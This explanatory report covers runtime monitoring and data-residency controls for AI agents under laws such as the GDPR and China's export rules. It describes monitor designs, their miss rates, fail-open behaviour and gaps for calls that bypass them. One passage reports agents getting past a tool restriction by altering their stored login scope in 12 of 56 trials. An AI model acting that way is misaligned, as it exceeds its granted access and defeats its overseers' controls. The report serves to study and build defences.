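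Researchers have seldom tested encoded rules across changes in the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of the legal status of small and medium-sized firms in Korea, reports that earlier studies compared encoded rules with an authority's own software, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome. It found none that used independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of a law. The review also includes a 2026 study by Vernie and Grabmair, in which software searched for places where language models' encodings of EU provisions disagreed, and experts examined the results.

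A company can use its agent's logs in a similar way. Before adopting a new version of a rule, it can run last year's tool calls through the old and new versions and have a lawyer examine every call whose result changes.

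## How can a rule be enforced at the moment an agent acts?

A rule in a policy language has no effect until a program applies it to the agent's calls. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of three ways to restrict agents to permitted tools. With only instructions in the prompt, the rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut the rate to 4% to 37%. When software outside the model hid the other tools, the rate was zero.

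Hiding a tool helps only if the agent never needs it. The booking agent needs the hotel service, and a lawful call to that service may differ from an unlawful one only in what it says about insulin. Software therefore has to check the contents of each call.

### From a proposed call to a decision

A runtime monitor could handle the booking in Singapore like this:

1. The model proposes the call. The policy enforcement point, which sits between the agent and its tools, holds it.
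2. The monitor labels the data (names, passport numbers, a health detail) and the purpose (business travel). It looks up the recipient and its country in the company's register.
3. The monitor sends this description to the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules.
4. The decision point chooses one of four answers: allow the call, redact part of it, block it, or refer it to a person. Here it orders the removal of "for insulin" and leaves "refrigerator needed".
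5. The decision point records its answer, with the facts and rules behind it.
6. The enforcement point sends the shortened call.

Reliable labelling is hard because agents write free text. A language model can help with labelling without deciding whether an action is allowed. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to extract facts about a call, such as where a value came from, and fixed rules then decide whether to allow it. In *Agentao*, Jin and Jiao (2026) of China's Ministry of Public Security similarly let the model propose actions and the host program authorise them, but they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

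A rule can be checked at several points, and the information available about a tool call differs at each. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested four of them in Oathpost, a monitoring system Shaw built: a wrapper in the agent's own code, a proxy on the network, a gateway in front of a tool server, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. The wrapper can read everything the agent passes to a tool, but not the network address the data goes to. The proxy can read the address but not the tool's description. A company that wants to check destinations would need the proxy, or a register that links each tool to a recipient and a country.

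Shaw sent the same test cases through all four places. Where a place could handle a case, its decision matched the others in 1,865 comparisons, with one exception. For a rare kind of input, the hook never consulted the decision point. A setting determines what happens when a system gets no decision. A system that "fails closed" refuses the call, and one that "fails open" lets it through and raises an alert. Oathpost fails open by default. Failing closed is safer for transfers abroad, but an outage of the decision point then stops every booking. Under either setting, a monitor can't judge calls that bypass it, as *guardscope* (2026) points out.

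*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a decision point that saves each decision to a log before it answers, and tests whether the log stays complete when parts of the system fail. Shaw caused crashes, network failures and other faults in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the log. A weaker version, which answered before the database had safely stored the record, lost seven decisions. Its tamper check did not detect the loss because the shorter log was still intact.

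Even a complete log lists decisions rather than actions. In the fault tests, 287 requests received no answer but appeared in the log, and 4,548 answers arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor who finds an approved booking call in the log can't conclude that the passport numbers went to Singapore.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

A filter that checks one message at a time misses violations that arise from several steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak the database. A content filter can find a social security number in the email, but it can't detect that the agent read restricted records beforehand.

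Data law has many such rules. Consent must come before the use it permits, and a valid deletion request restricts what the company may do afterwards.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

`risk of violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)`

The path is the sequence of steps the agent has taken. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path, such as a rule that allows or forbids sending email regardless of what the agent did before. A prompt only makes some paths less likely. The last input could hold the company-wide count needed to apply China's data export thresholds, but every agent would have to update the same count, which is harder than checking one agent's history.

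The organisation's state also matters when agents work together. In a bank, an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal might delegate a task to a trading agent. Each may stay within its own permissions, but together they may breach the barrier between the two departments. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experiments, but others have built languages for writing such rules. Rules in the *VIGIL* (2026) language resemble access rules but cover the whole run, including the order of events.

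### The C-Trace study

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) provides the most direct test of data law at runtime. Its monitor, C-Trace, checks four principles of the GDPR. It represents a run as a sequence of events, each of which is a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. The monitor labels each event with the categories of data it contains and the purposes it serves. The company declares its purposes in advance, assigns each tool to one, and lists the data necessary for each purpose.

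The four principles then become predicates, which are conditions that a run either meets or breaks. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ⇒ means "requires that".

| Principle | Predicate | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | `∀i, c ∈ C(eᵢ), π ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(π)` | An earlier event must record consent to the purpose, unless the company relies on a legitimate interest. |
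| Purpose limitation | `∀i, π ∈ Π(eᵢ): π ∈ Declared` | The company must have declared every purpose. |
| Data minimisation | `∀i: eᵢ = ToolCall ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ necessary(π), over all π ∈ Π(eᵢ)` | A tool call may contain only data on the list for one of its purposes. |
| Erasure | `∀i, j: eᵢ = Erasure(s) ∧ j > i ⇒ ¬discloses(eⱼ, s)` | After a person s asks for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's data. |

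Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that she agreed to marketing yesterday. The agent prepares a marketing email, and the monitor searches the run for a consent event. Only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create one, so her statement doesn't count and the monitor blocks the email. The minimisation predicate relies just as much on the company's preparation, because it needs the company's list of necessary data.

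Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents:

| Agent | Legal basis | Data listed as necessary for its main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | Consent | Email address, order number |
| Airline assistant | Consent | Email address, order number |
| Medical records assistant | Explicit consent | Date of birth, email address, health data, order number |
| Bank onboarding assistant | Legal obligation | Address, date of birth, email address, government ID |

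They adapted the first three agents from published designs and wrote the fourth. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was old and small by December 2026. The agents did not refuse requests, so that the test measured only the monitor. Each agent went through 400 conversations that tried to induce a violation, 100 for each principle, and another 100 that were lawful.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same conversations with no monitor, with a keyword filter and with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data. They also tried blocking at random on the lawful conversations. A separate program decided whether a violation had got through. Averaged over the four agents, the shares of attack conversations in which one did were:

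| Protection | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 77% | 43% |
| Keyword filter | 78% | 49% | 0% | 41% |
| Presidio | 78% | 55% | 18% | 41% |
| C-Trace with perfect labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filters worked reasonably well against excessive data, which is visible in a single call. They did little about consent and erasure because they kept no history. The keyword filter blocked nearly all of the bank's lawful conversations because opening an account requires a government ID. Random blocking interfered with 72% to 88% of lawful conversations, while C-Trace with perfect labels interfered with none.

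The zeros in the last row show that the predicates correctly express the rules the researchers wrote. They don't show how the monitor would perform in a company, where labels contain mistakes. To simulate this, Kahani and colleagues randomly removed data labels and measured how many real violations C-Trace then missed. Separately, they added false labels and measured how many lawful conversations it blocked. The ranges cover the four agents:

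| Share of labels disturbed | Missed, consent | Missed, purpose | Missed, minimisation | Missed, erasure | Lawful conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The researchers left the purpose labels intact, so enforcement of purpose limitation did not get worse. Those labels come mostly from the company's list of tools, so they may well be more reliable than data labels, but the test doesn't measure that.

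The researchers also gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its judgments matched their program's in 88% of cases overall and in at least 99% for minimisation and erasure, but in only 71% for consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when reusing a support channel requires consent. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the agents, so its judgments are weak evidence of what the law means. They do suggest that a monitor can apply its consent rule perfectly and still block calls that another reader would allow.

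The checks added little delay. Evaluating the predicates took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event on a laptop. A complete decision takes longer because the request has to reach the decision point and the answer has to be logged. Shaw measured medians between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds for the four interception points, also on a laptop. Even the slowest would add less than three seconds to a run with 30 tool calls.

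### A fifth predicate, for destinations

C-Trace tests no rule on cross-border transfers. The following predicate is only an illustration of how one might look in the same notation, and nobody has tested it:

`∀i, o ∈ O(eᵢ): sends(eᵢ) ∧ abroad(o, r(eᵢ)) ⇒ ∃g ∈ G: covers(g, o, r(eᵢ), C(eᵢ), Π(eᵢ), tᵢ)`

O(e) is the set of places whose transfer rules apply to the data, r(e) is the recipient, and t is the time of the event. G is the company's register of legal grounds, such as signed standard clauses. The predicate requires that, for every place in O(e) from which the recipient counts as abroad, G contains a ground that covers this recipient, data and purpose at time t.

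In the hotel booking, the Madrid employee's name originates in the EU, and the company's lawyers could enter the GDPR's exception for occasional contracts as the ground. If they enter no ground for her diabetes, the monitor blocks the words about insulin. The Shanghai employee's name has two origins, China and the EU, because the file passed through Frankfurt. The name therefore needs a ground under both Chinese and EU law.

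Applying the word "covers" requires a legal judgement that a lawyer has to make beforehand. C-Trace would also need a seventh kind of event for the prompts that the program sends to the model, which were the largest flow of data abroad in the booking run.

Navaie's gate on outgoing data is closer to a transfer rule than C-Trace is, because it checks the recipient's region. But its sample code doesn't check where the data came from. If "EU" were the permitted region, the gate would let the Shanghai employee's details go to a hotel in Lisbon without checking whether Chinese law allowed the export.

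The closest tested example of a destination rule comes from military simulation. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that organises medical evacuations. Their monitor keeps a map of computer systems and the channels between them, and each system belongs to a domain such as "medical" or "partner". A record that identifies a casualty must not be in a forbidden domain or be connected to one by an open channel, so the monitor can refuse to open a channel before any record moves. A company could similarly stop an agent from connecting to an unassessed foreign service while staff files are in the agent's context.

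The monitor combines this map with rules on timing and on the content of text. In simulations of two military settings and one civil one, the combination stopped every attack without blocking any lawful action, while each part alone let through a substantial share of the attacks. After about 80% of refusals, the agent found a permitted way to finish its task. The data residency rule in the civil setting required only that at least one copy of the data stay in an approved store. This resembles a localization duty and would not prevent a second copy from going abroad.

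### Labels that follow the data

Enforcing a destination rule requires tracking where each detail came from, even after the program has combined three staff files in one context. Information-flow control attaches a label to data and keeps the label with the data as it moves. In *SPA* (2026), the agent's context has a label that combines the labels of everything the planning model has processed, and software checks each later call against it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic rule for outgoing data, which allows a call only if all of its recipients may read what it contains.

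Labels help when the agent rephrases something, because a filter that searches for "insulin" won't recognise "medicine that has to stay cold". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the checker the full set of records the agent may have drawn on, and code outside the model compares them with the destination, so the agent's choice of words matters much less.

But labels accumulate. After the booking agent has read the files from Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles, its context carries the restrictions of all three. A strict monitor would then block even the hotel search, which contains only a city, dates and a number of rooms, because the model wrote it after reading the files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and warns that it can keep agents from finishing legitimate tasks.

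One remedy is to keep the planning model away from the data. The planner could work with "traveller 1" while a second model reads the staff file, so the hotel search would carry no restrictions. However, the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that methods that track data through such placeholders add substantial overhead, which makes them less practical for agents that have to respond quickly.

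### Checking an agent against a privacy policy

A company's privacy policy is another source of rules, and AudAgent (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) automatically turns it into a monitor. Four language models separately read the policy and extract, for each type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The system accepts a type of data if at least three models found it.

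If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, agreement among three of the four would give about 94% confidence. The models probably share some errors, so the true figure may be lower. Voting can also discard a correct answer. Only one model identified a type of data mentioned in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, and the vote removed it.

AudAgent then builds a small automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, for each type of data. An email address might move from "collected" to "used" to "disclosed", with a timer for the retention period. If the agent tries to send the address to a service the policy doesn't allow, the automaton has no permitted move, so AudAgent raises an alert or blocks the call. It also treats data the policy doesn't mention as a violation.

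This checks whether an agent keeps its provider's promises, which may be weaker than the law. None of the four policies that Zheng and colleagues examined explicitly protected US social security numbers, and only one of four agents refused to process them whichever tool it used. The researchers added a built-in rule to block such numbers. The model of a policy also has a gap for transfers, because it records who receives the data but not in which country.

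AudAgent added between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to a task. It uses Presidio to find personal data, but it missed 25% of the items in one set of 100 texts and 48% in another. Although the measures differ, these rates are closer to the 25% and 50% rows of the C-Trace noise test than to the 10% row, which Kahani and colleagues call realistic.

### Removing the choice from the model

Some rules need no labelling, because the company can design its tools so that the model has no way to make the forbidden request. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to software that serves many hotels from one database. Usually the agent names a hotel when it requests reservations, and the tool checks whether the user may see them. But some users manage several hotels, so a misled agent could pass the check and still fetch the wrong hotel's reservations.

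Baig and colleagues removed the hotel's identifier from the tool. The agent can ask for reservations by date or status, and the server takes the hotel from the user's verified login. In an experiment with 373 trials, the ordinary tool served all 26 requests that agents made for data outside the task, even though its permission check worked correctly. With the identifier removed, agents could not phrase such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the restriction by altering the stored login scope, so the scope needs cryptographic protection.

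The booking company could give each office's agent a login that works only for that office's database, so a request from Madrid could not open a Shanghai file. One colleague could then no longer book for all three offices, so the company would have to decide whether that convenience is worth the exposure. It could also build a fixed recipient into each booking tool instead of letting the model supply an address. Isolation works well for limits that stay the same across tasks, but not for those that depend on the trip.

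### Legal clearance as a condition of execution

Two proposals would build legal approval into the infrastructure that agents use. *Technical Enforcement of the European GDPR and Global Data-Protection Constraints* (Das, 2026) proposes preventing every sensitive operation from having any outside effect until it has been checked twice. A protected system would check the identity, purpose, data, recipient and destination, and a second component would check them again immediately before release. If the agent changed the recipient after approval, the approval would lapse.

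Das accepts that people would still have to decide whether a transfer mechanism is lawful. The proposal is meant for systems where a leak would be catastrophic, and Das thinks ordinary controls may be enough for most commercial uses. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document in the format used by the body that develops internet standards. It has no official status as a standard and expires on 9 March 2027.

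*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor written by the company alone can limit what an agent reaches but can't establish the legal authority under which it acts. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. Machine-readable legal instruments would then apply the legislation in force at the time of each act. The paper lists both empirical validation and a basis in legislation as open questions, so companies can't yet rely on either proposal.

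### How small errors add up

A monitor that is right 99% of the time may sound adequate, but an agent makes many calls. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of an unlawful disclosure that the monitor misses, and the errors are independent. The chance that 100 calls all go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore:

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%`

At an error rate of 1% per call, even ten calls give a nearly 10% chance of at least one error. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 calls, the company would need an error rate of about 0.1% per call. Baig and colleagues argue against relying on detection to keep customers' data apart for the same reason, because even a small miss rate produces disclosures when there are many requests.

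In practice, errors are often correlated. If the labelling software doesn't recognise health notes in Chinese, it may miss every such note from Shanghai while working perfectly in Madrid. The chance of an error-free day is then higher than the formula gives, but a single flaw can expose hundreds of people's data before anyone notices. A company should therefore test its labels separately for each language and office.

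If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of lawful calls, a task with 100 such calls has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. General rules can cause many more false alarms. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs against five rules, such as one that requires approval before an irreversible action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of harmless runs in banking tasks. At the average rate, a company whose agent handled 200 lawful tasks a day would have to stop or review about 59 of them.

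The rules did badly mainly because the recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every payment or email of a risky type, even if someone had authorised it. The recordings also lacked times, which a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours" requires. A company can avoid these problems by recording approvals and times from the start.

Referring doubtful calls to a person reduces wrong blocks but creates a queue. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many agents can generate more requests than people can properly review. An employee who waits too long for a hotel may book it herself on a website the company has never assessed. The company could reserve review for calls where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as sending health data to a new country, and accept more wrong blocks there than for calls that send a colleague's name.

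Navaie recommends introducing such a gate gradually. At first it only records what it would have blocked, then it blocks a small share of the traffic, and it takes over fully once its error rates and delays meet set targets. Staff can override a block for a limited time, and the system logs each override.

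## How can data be kept in one country, and how can that be proved?

A monitor can block a call to the wrong country, and a company can also set up its systems so that less data leaves. The booking run sent personal data out of the European Economic Area at least ten times, and at least six of these were prompts to the model in Virginia. If the model ran in the EU and nobody outside could open the data, those transfers would stop. The hotel booking in Singapore, the emails to Shanghai and Los Angeles, and the engineer's login from Shanghai would remain.

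Some organisations, such as Texas clinics and operators of critical infrastructure in China, must by law keep data in their own country. Others choose to do so because they would rather not have to justify a transfer abroad.

### Hosting the model in a chosen region

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and customers can often choose which region handles their requests. The choice may apply to where the provider stores data, where the model runs, or where other software prepares the text for the model. Providers treat these locations separately, so a setting called "data residency" may cover only storage.

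A US company wanted its engineers to use the coding agent Claude Code, but only if Amazon's cloud processed every prompt, answer and intermediate step in London. Sending the requests from London was not enough to ensure this. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the team setting this up first tried the newest endpoint, hit a limitation and went back to an older interface.

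OpenAI lets customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models, store data in ten regions. It runs models within the chosen region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a customer chooses Canada or Singapore, OpenAI stores the customer's data there but may process prompts elsewhere. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the same regions for large organisations that use the chatbot.

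Anthropic's own API has two settings for where a model runs, "us" and "global", and stores data only in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. A company that wants Claude to run in Europe has to use it through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the options for each cloud. In November 2026, the European option on Microsoft's cloud was still listed as "coming soon".

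| Service | Where the customer can make the model run | Where the provider can store data | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | US, Europe, UAE | Ten regions | 10% on eligible models released since 5 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT for enterprises | US, Europe, UAE | Ten regions | None for storage |
| Claude, Anthropic's API | US | US | 10% on Claude 4.6 and later |
| Claude, Amazon's cloud | US, Canada, Europe, Asia-Pacific | The chosen region | Set by Amazon |
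| Claude, Google's cloud | US, Europe, Asia-Pacific | The chosen region | Set by Google |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists mainland China. If the Shanghai office had to keep its files there, it would need to use a Chinese provider or run a model on its own servers.

Microsoft promises that AI data from EU customers stays within its "EU Data Boundary" unless the customer directs otherwise. It has also announced in-country processing for its Copilot assistant in 15 countries.

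### What regional hosting leaves out

These offers have exceptions, and an agent can run into several in one task. The most important exception for agents is that when an agent searches the web or calls another company's tool, that company handles the data on its own terms. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* gives Slack and Google Drive as examples of connected services that may process data outside the United States even when the setting is on. In the booking run, a European endpoint would not stop the agent from sending the passport numbers to Singapore.

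OpenAI's regional guarantee for ChatGPT covers the model's work on graphics processors, but text from an uploaded PDF or Word file may be extracted outside the region before the model receives it. An employee who uploads a passport scan as a PDF could therefore send it abroad, even though the model runs in Europe. The API's guarantee excludes "system data", which includes support requests and the template that tells the model how to structure its answer. If a developer wrote employees' names into that template, the guarantee would not cover those names.

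An agent's memory has to be checked separately, because it may not be stored where the agent's tools run. Anthropic offers a hosted agent whose tools can run on the customer's own servers, but Anthropic still stores the contents of any attached memory. If the booking company used this service, the note about the refrigerator would be stored in the United States.

Providers may also use spare capacity in other countries. Under a setting called flex routing, Microsoft may process European customers' Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. In June 2026 the setting was on by default for European customers who had joined after 25 March, though an administrator could switch it off.

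A subprocessor can also be outside the region. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models in Copilot, but in the first half of 2026 the EU Data Boundary did not cover them. The general setting for these models was off by default in Europe, but a separate setting for them in some Office apps was on by default for newer European customers. An administrator who checked only the general setting could easily miss the separate one.

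Remote access by support staff raises the same problem as in the TikTok case. In 2024, Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* stated that staff outside the boundary would sometimes access stored data remotely. Microsoft acknowledged that European law treats this as a transfer even though the data stays in European data centres. Its safeguards include controlling access and preventing lasting storage at the remote end.

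Cheaper plans may offer more limited data residency. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* says that on this plan the chosen region applies only to storage, and that safety and abuse-monitoring data stays in the United States regardless.

The exceptions also change. Microsoft's public list of changes to its boundary shows that it ended several exceptions in 2024 and 2025. It then added one for Anthropic's models in January 2026 and another for several Copilot products in April. A company that last read the documentation in late 2025 would have missed both.

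### Local models and divided work

A company can avoid a provider's exceptions by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. No outside company then receives the prompts, but the company has to pay for the hardware, keep the software secure and use only models it can run itself. An agent using a local model can still send data abroad when it calls a foreign hotel service.

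Some companies use a local model only for the work that they can't send elsewhere. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, did this when it built an agent to search thousands of pages of regulatory filings. The filings contain many charts and figures, so the agent could not ignore images. But Canadian data residency requirements prevented the company from sending sensitive regulatory data to cloud services hosted abroad. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ruled out the main provider's image model, which ran only on foreign servers.

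The pipeline therefore divides the work:

1. The main agent searches short passages of text.
2. If a document looks important enough, the agent requests the full version.
3. A weaker model in Canada reads the charts and figures.
4. That model returns its findings to the main agent as text.

In the company's logs, de Costa and colleagues counted 67 searches of short passages and 7 readings of full documents. Reading a full document took 0.7 to 12.1 seconds. All six recorded runs on the regulatory filings succeeded and took a median of about 92 seconds.

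These figures show that the agent seldom needed full documents, but not how accurately the Canadian model read the charts. De Costa and colleagues describe that model as weaker at general reasoning but sufficient for extracting information, and they report no test of either claim. The main agent would have difficulty detecting an error because it receives only the text.

The division also works only if the law allows the main model to receive that text. A sentence that gives next year's planned spending reveals as much as the chart it came from. If the main model ran abroad, the company would be exporting the chart's contents even though the image stayed in Canada.

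### Removing personal data before it reaches the model

If a company can't move the model, it can change the data it sends to the model. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Its language model runs on another company's endpoint, which they consider the hardest point in the system to control.

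The applicant's documents never go to that endpoint. Software inside the permitted area first extracts the few fields the identity check requires. A redaction proxy, a program between the agent and the model, then deletes personal details or replaces them with codes. The model works with what is left, and the list that links codes to people stays inside the permitted area.

Guda and colleagues report that about four in five cases finished on the same day. The earlier mix of automated rules and manual work had taken a median of two to three days. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, partly because the model had no access to details outside the chosen fields.

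Those results measure only speed. The paper gives no figure for how often personal data got past the proxy, so the claim that it helps with data residency rests on its design. The company's records are confidential, and the researchers' published code runs on synthetic data. The researchers rate the proxy as preventing residency violations at the model's endpoint, but this assumes that the proxy is inside the permitted area and recognises every personal detail.

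The second assumption is doubtful for an agent that reads ordinary messages. The tool AudAgent used to find personal data missed at least a quarter of it in tests. Fixed fields from an identity document are probably easier to redact than a passing mention of a colleague's illness in an email.

Replacing names with codes may not take the data outside the GDPR. The records remain personal data for the company that holds the list matching codes to names. They are also personal data for the model's provider if it could reasonably identify the people, and a job title with a travel date may be enough to do so.

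For the booking agent, such a proxy would suit the prompts to Virginia but not the booking in Singapore, which needs real names.

### An experiment with geographic access rules

The methods described so far control where a company sends its own data. In a data space, organisations keep their data on their own systems and share it under machine-readable terms, which can limit where the recipient is located. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could negotiate access under such terms.

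The researchers set up three simulated data providers and one consumer. The providers wrote their terms in ODRL, the policy language for data sharing. One provider accepted consumers anywhere in the EU, another only in Germany, and the third only in the German state of Lower Saxony. Between runs, the researchers changed the consumer's digitally signed credential to place it in Hannover, Munich, Paris, Madrid or San Francisco.

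An extraction agent read the terms, chose a dataset and asked for a contract. A verification agent checked the contract against the terms and reported whether the request had succeeded. Both used the same small Mistral model, which ran on the researchers' own machines so that no outside provider received the data.

The geographic test had 600 runs:

| Situation | Runs | Data delivered | Verification agent's result |
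|---|---|---|---|
| The consumer's location met the terms | 270 | In about nine out of ten runs | Confirmed 86% as complete |
| The consumer's location broke the terms | 210 | Never | Wrongly approved 2 |
| No provider had a suitable offer | 120 | Never | Wrongly approved 1 |

The verification agent approved 3 of the 330 runs it should have rejected, or about 1%. Two of the errors involved consumers in Paris and Madrid that asked for data reserved for Germany.

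No data moved in these three runs because each provider's own software verified the signature on the consumer's credential and compared the certified location with the terms before agreeing to a contract. A consumer in Paris could not get a contract for the German dataset, whatever the consumer's agents concluded. Grunewald and colleagues suggest replacing the verification agent's judgement with a fixed policy engine. They also note that an agent running on the same model as the agents it checks may repeat their mistakes.

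The experiment supports having the party that holds the data make the decisive check. In the booking run, the Shanghai database would reject the request for a staff file, so protecting the file would not depend on the agent in Frankfurt leaving it alone.

The test covered only the decision to hand over data. A credential listing Hannover as the location doesn't prevent the consumer from copying a file to Virginia afterwards, and the researchers' design did not cover later use. They also assumed that both sides were honest and ran all the simulated parties in one local test environment. The result would not hold if the issuer certified a false location.

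### Evidence from logs and audits

A company that keeps data in one country may have to prove it to a regulator or customer. It can log which endpoint each prompt went to and what the agent sent. With Claude, each response also includes a field giving the location where the model ran. The company can save this field with each step, but the field is the provider's own statement about where it processed the data. Anthropic also lets a company restrict a workspace to chosen locations, so that a request for any other location returns an error.

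Logs are useful only if someone can connect the entries that belong to the same case. Guda and colleagues' identity-check system recorded its tool calls, but auditors couldn't match them to individual applicants. The team then added a case number to every call, which required changing and retesting every tool. After that, internal auditors could use the number to reconstruct every step of a case.

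The researchers also proved mathematically that a program can decide from these records whether a case met their five controls. The proof assumes that every call goes through the logging software and that nobody can alter the log. It also takes the proxy's location as given, so even a perfect log of this kind would not prove where the servers are.

An outside auditor can compare the log with the network settings, read the contracts with subprocessors, examine the list of staff who have access and visit the data centre. But an audit covers a sample of systems over a limited period, and the company needs to check what the auditor examined. Anthropic lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common form of security audit, that covers security, availability and confidentiality, but none of these categories guarantees that data stayed in a particular country.

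### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation gives a company evidence about a distant server that doesn't depend only on the operator's word. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company's software sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
2. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key held in the chip.
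4. The company checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
5. If both are correct, the company sends its data, encrypted so that only the approved software can open it.

Confidential computing combines this check with a protected area of the processor and encrypted memory. The model can process a prompt as plain text inside that area, where the cloud operator's staff can't read it. This may partly answer the EDPB's objection, in its 2021 recommendations, that encryption does little for hosted models. It is unclear whether European regulators would accept confidential computing as a sufficient safeguard for a transfer.

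A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved software, but not where the chip is, because a server in Frankfurt and one in Virginia can produce the same fingerprint. It also doesn't prove that the software treats the data lawfully. The attestation will still be valid if the approved program copies each prompt to a log in another country. The company has to examine the program itself and separately check any outside tools the agent calls.

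The cloud operator can show where each chip is by keeping a signed register of which chip is in which building. The company then has to trust the operator, or an auditor who has inspected the building. Someone with physical possession of a server may also be able to extract its keys, so the method protects less against the operator than against an outsider.

Timing can provide more independent evidence. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a fast answer puts a limit on the distance:

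`greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2`

If a computer in Frankfurt sends the random number and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Virginia, which is about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, unless someone has copied its key. But it could be in London or Zurich, both outside the EU. Measurements from several cities would narrow the area, although the time the chip takes to sign makes every estimate less precise. A slow answer doesn't show whether the chip is near or far, because a nearby server on a congested network can take as long as a distant one.

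This method can show that a chip is not on another continent, but it is much less useful near a border. It also locates only the chip that responded to the test, and the provider may keep a second copy of the data on an untested server.

### Is localization worth it?

Supporters of localization argue that a regulator can supervise data better when it is stored in the regulator's own country. The regulator can inspect a local server, question the people who run it and enforce an order against them. The TikTok inquiry partly supports this, because the Irish commission learned from TikTok itself that some European data had been stored in China. A regulator has few ways to check a company's statements about servers in a country where it has no powers.

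Supporters of keeping data in one country also want to reduce foreign access to it. Local storage helps most when no foreign company or employee can open the data, as when a company runs a model on its own servers. It helps less if a foreign company owns the local data centre, because a foreign court or authority may order that company to hand over the data.

Critics reply that where data is stored has little bearing on who can read it. The TikTok case also supports them, since the fine concerned remote access rather than storage. Under Microsoft's exception for support staff, data stored in Europe can be accessed remotely too. Storing data in a particular country also doesn't stop a hacker, or an agent that shares more than it needs to.

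The drawbacks of keeping data in one place vary by region. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% more for regional processing on their newer models, so a company that spends $50,000 a month on them would pay another $5,000. That seems modest for a large company that would otherwise have to justify many data transfers. The loss of features can matter more. In August 2026, ChatGPT customers who required processing in the United Arab Emirates could use only GPT-5.2, an older model, and had no image generation. Ontario Power Generation had to use a weaker model for its charts. Customers in the United States or the EU give up much less, so a strict localization rule is probably a greater burden on companies in small markets than in large ones.

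The critics are right about rules that cover only storage, because these rules don't restrict remote access and can still make a company pay for separate infrastructure. The case for localization is better when the rule also covers processing and access, because fewer people can then read the data. But keeping processing and access in one country is harder to achieve and to prove, as the providers' exceptions show.

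A European endpoint would probably be worth a 10% surcharge to the booking company if the company switched off any overflow routing and checked who else could open the prompts. It would then have at least six fewer transfers to justify on every run. Running its own model just to choose hotels would be harder to defend, since the names would still have to go to Singapore.

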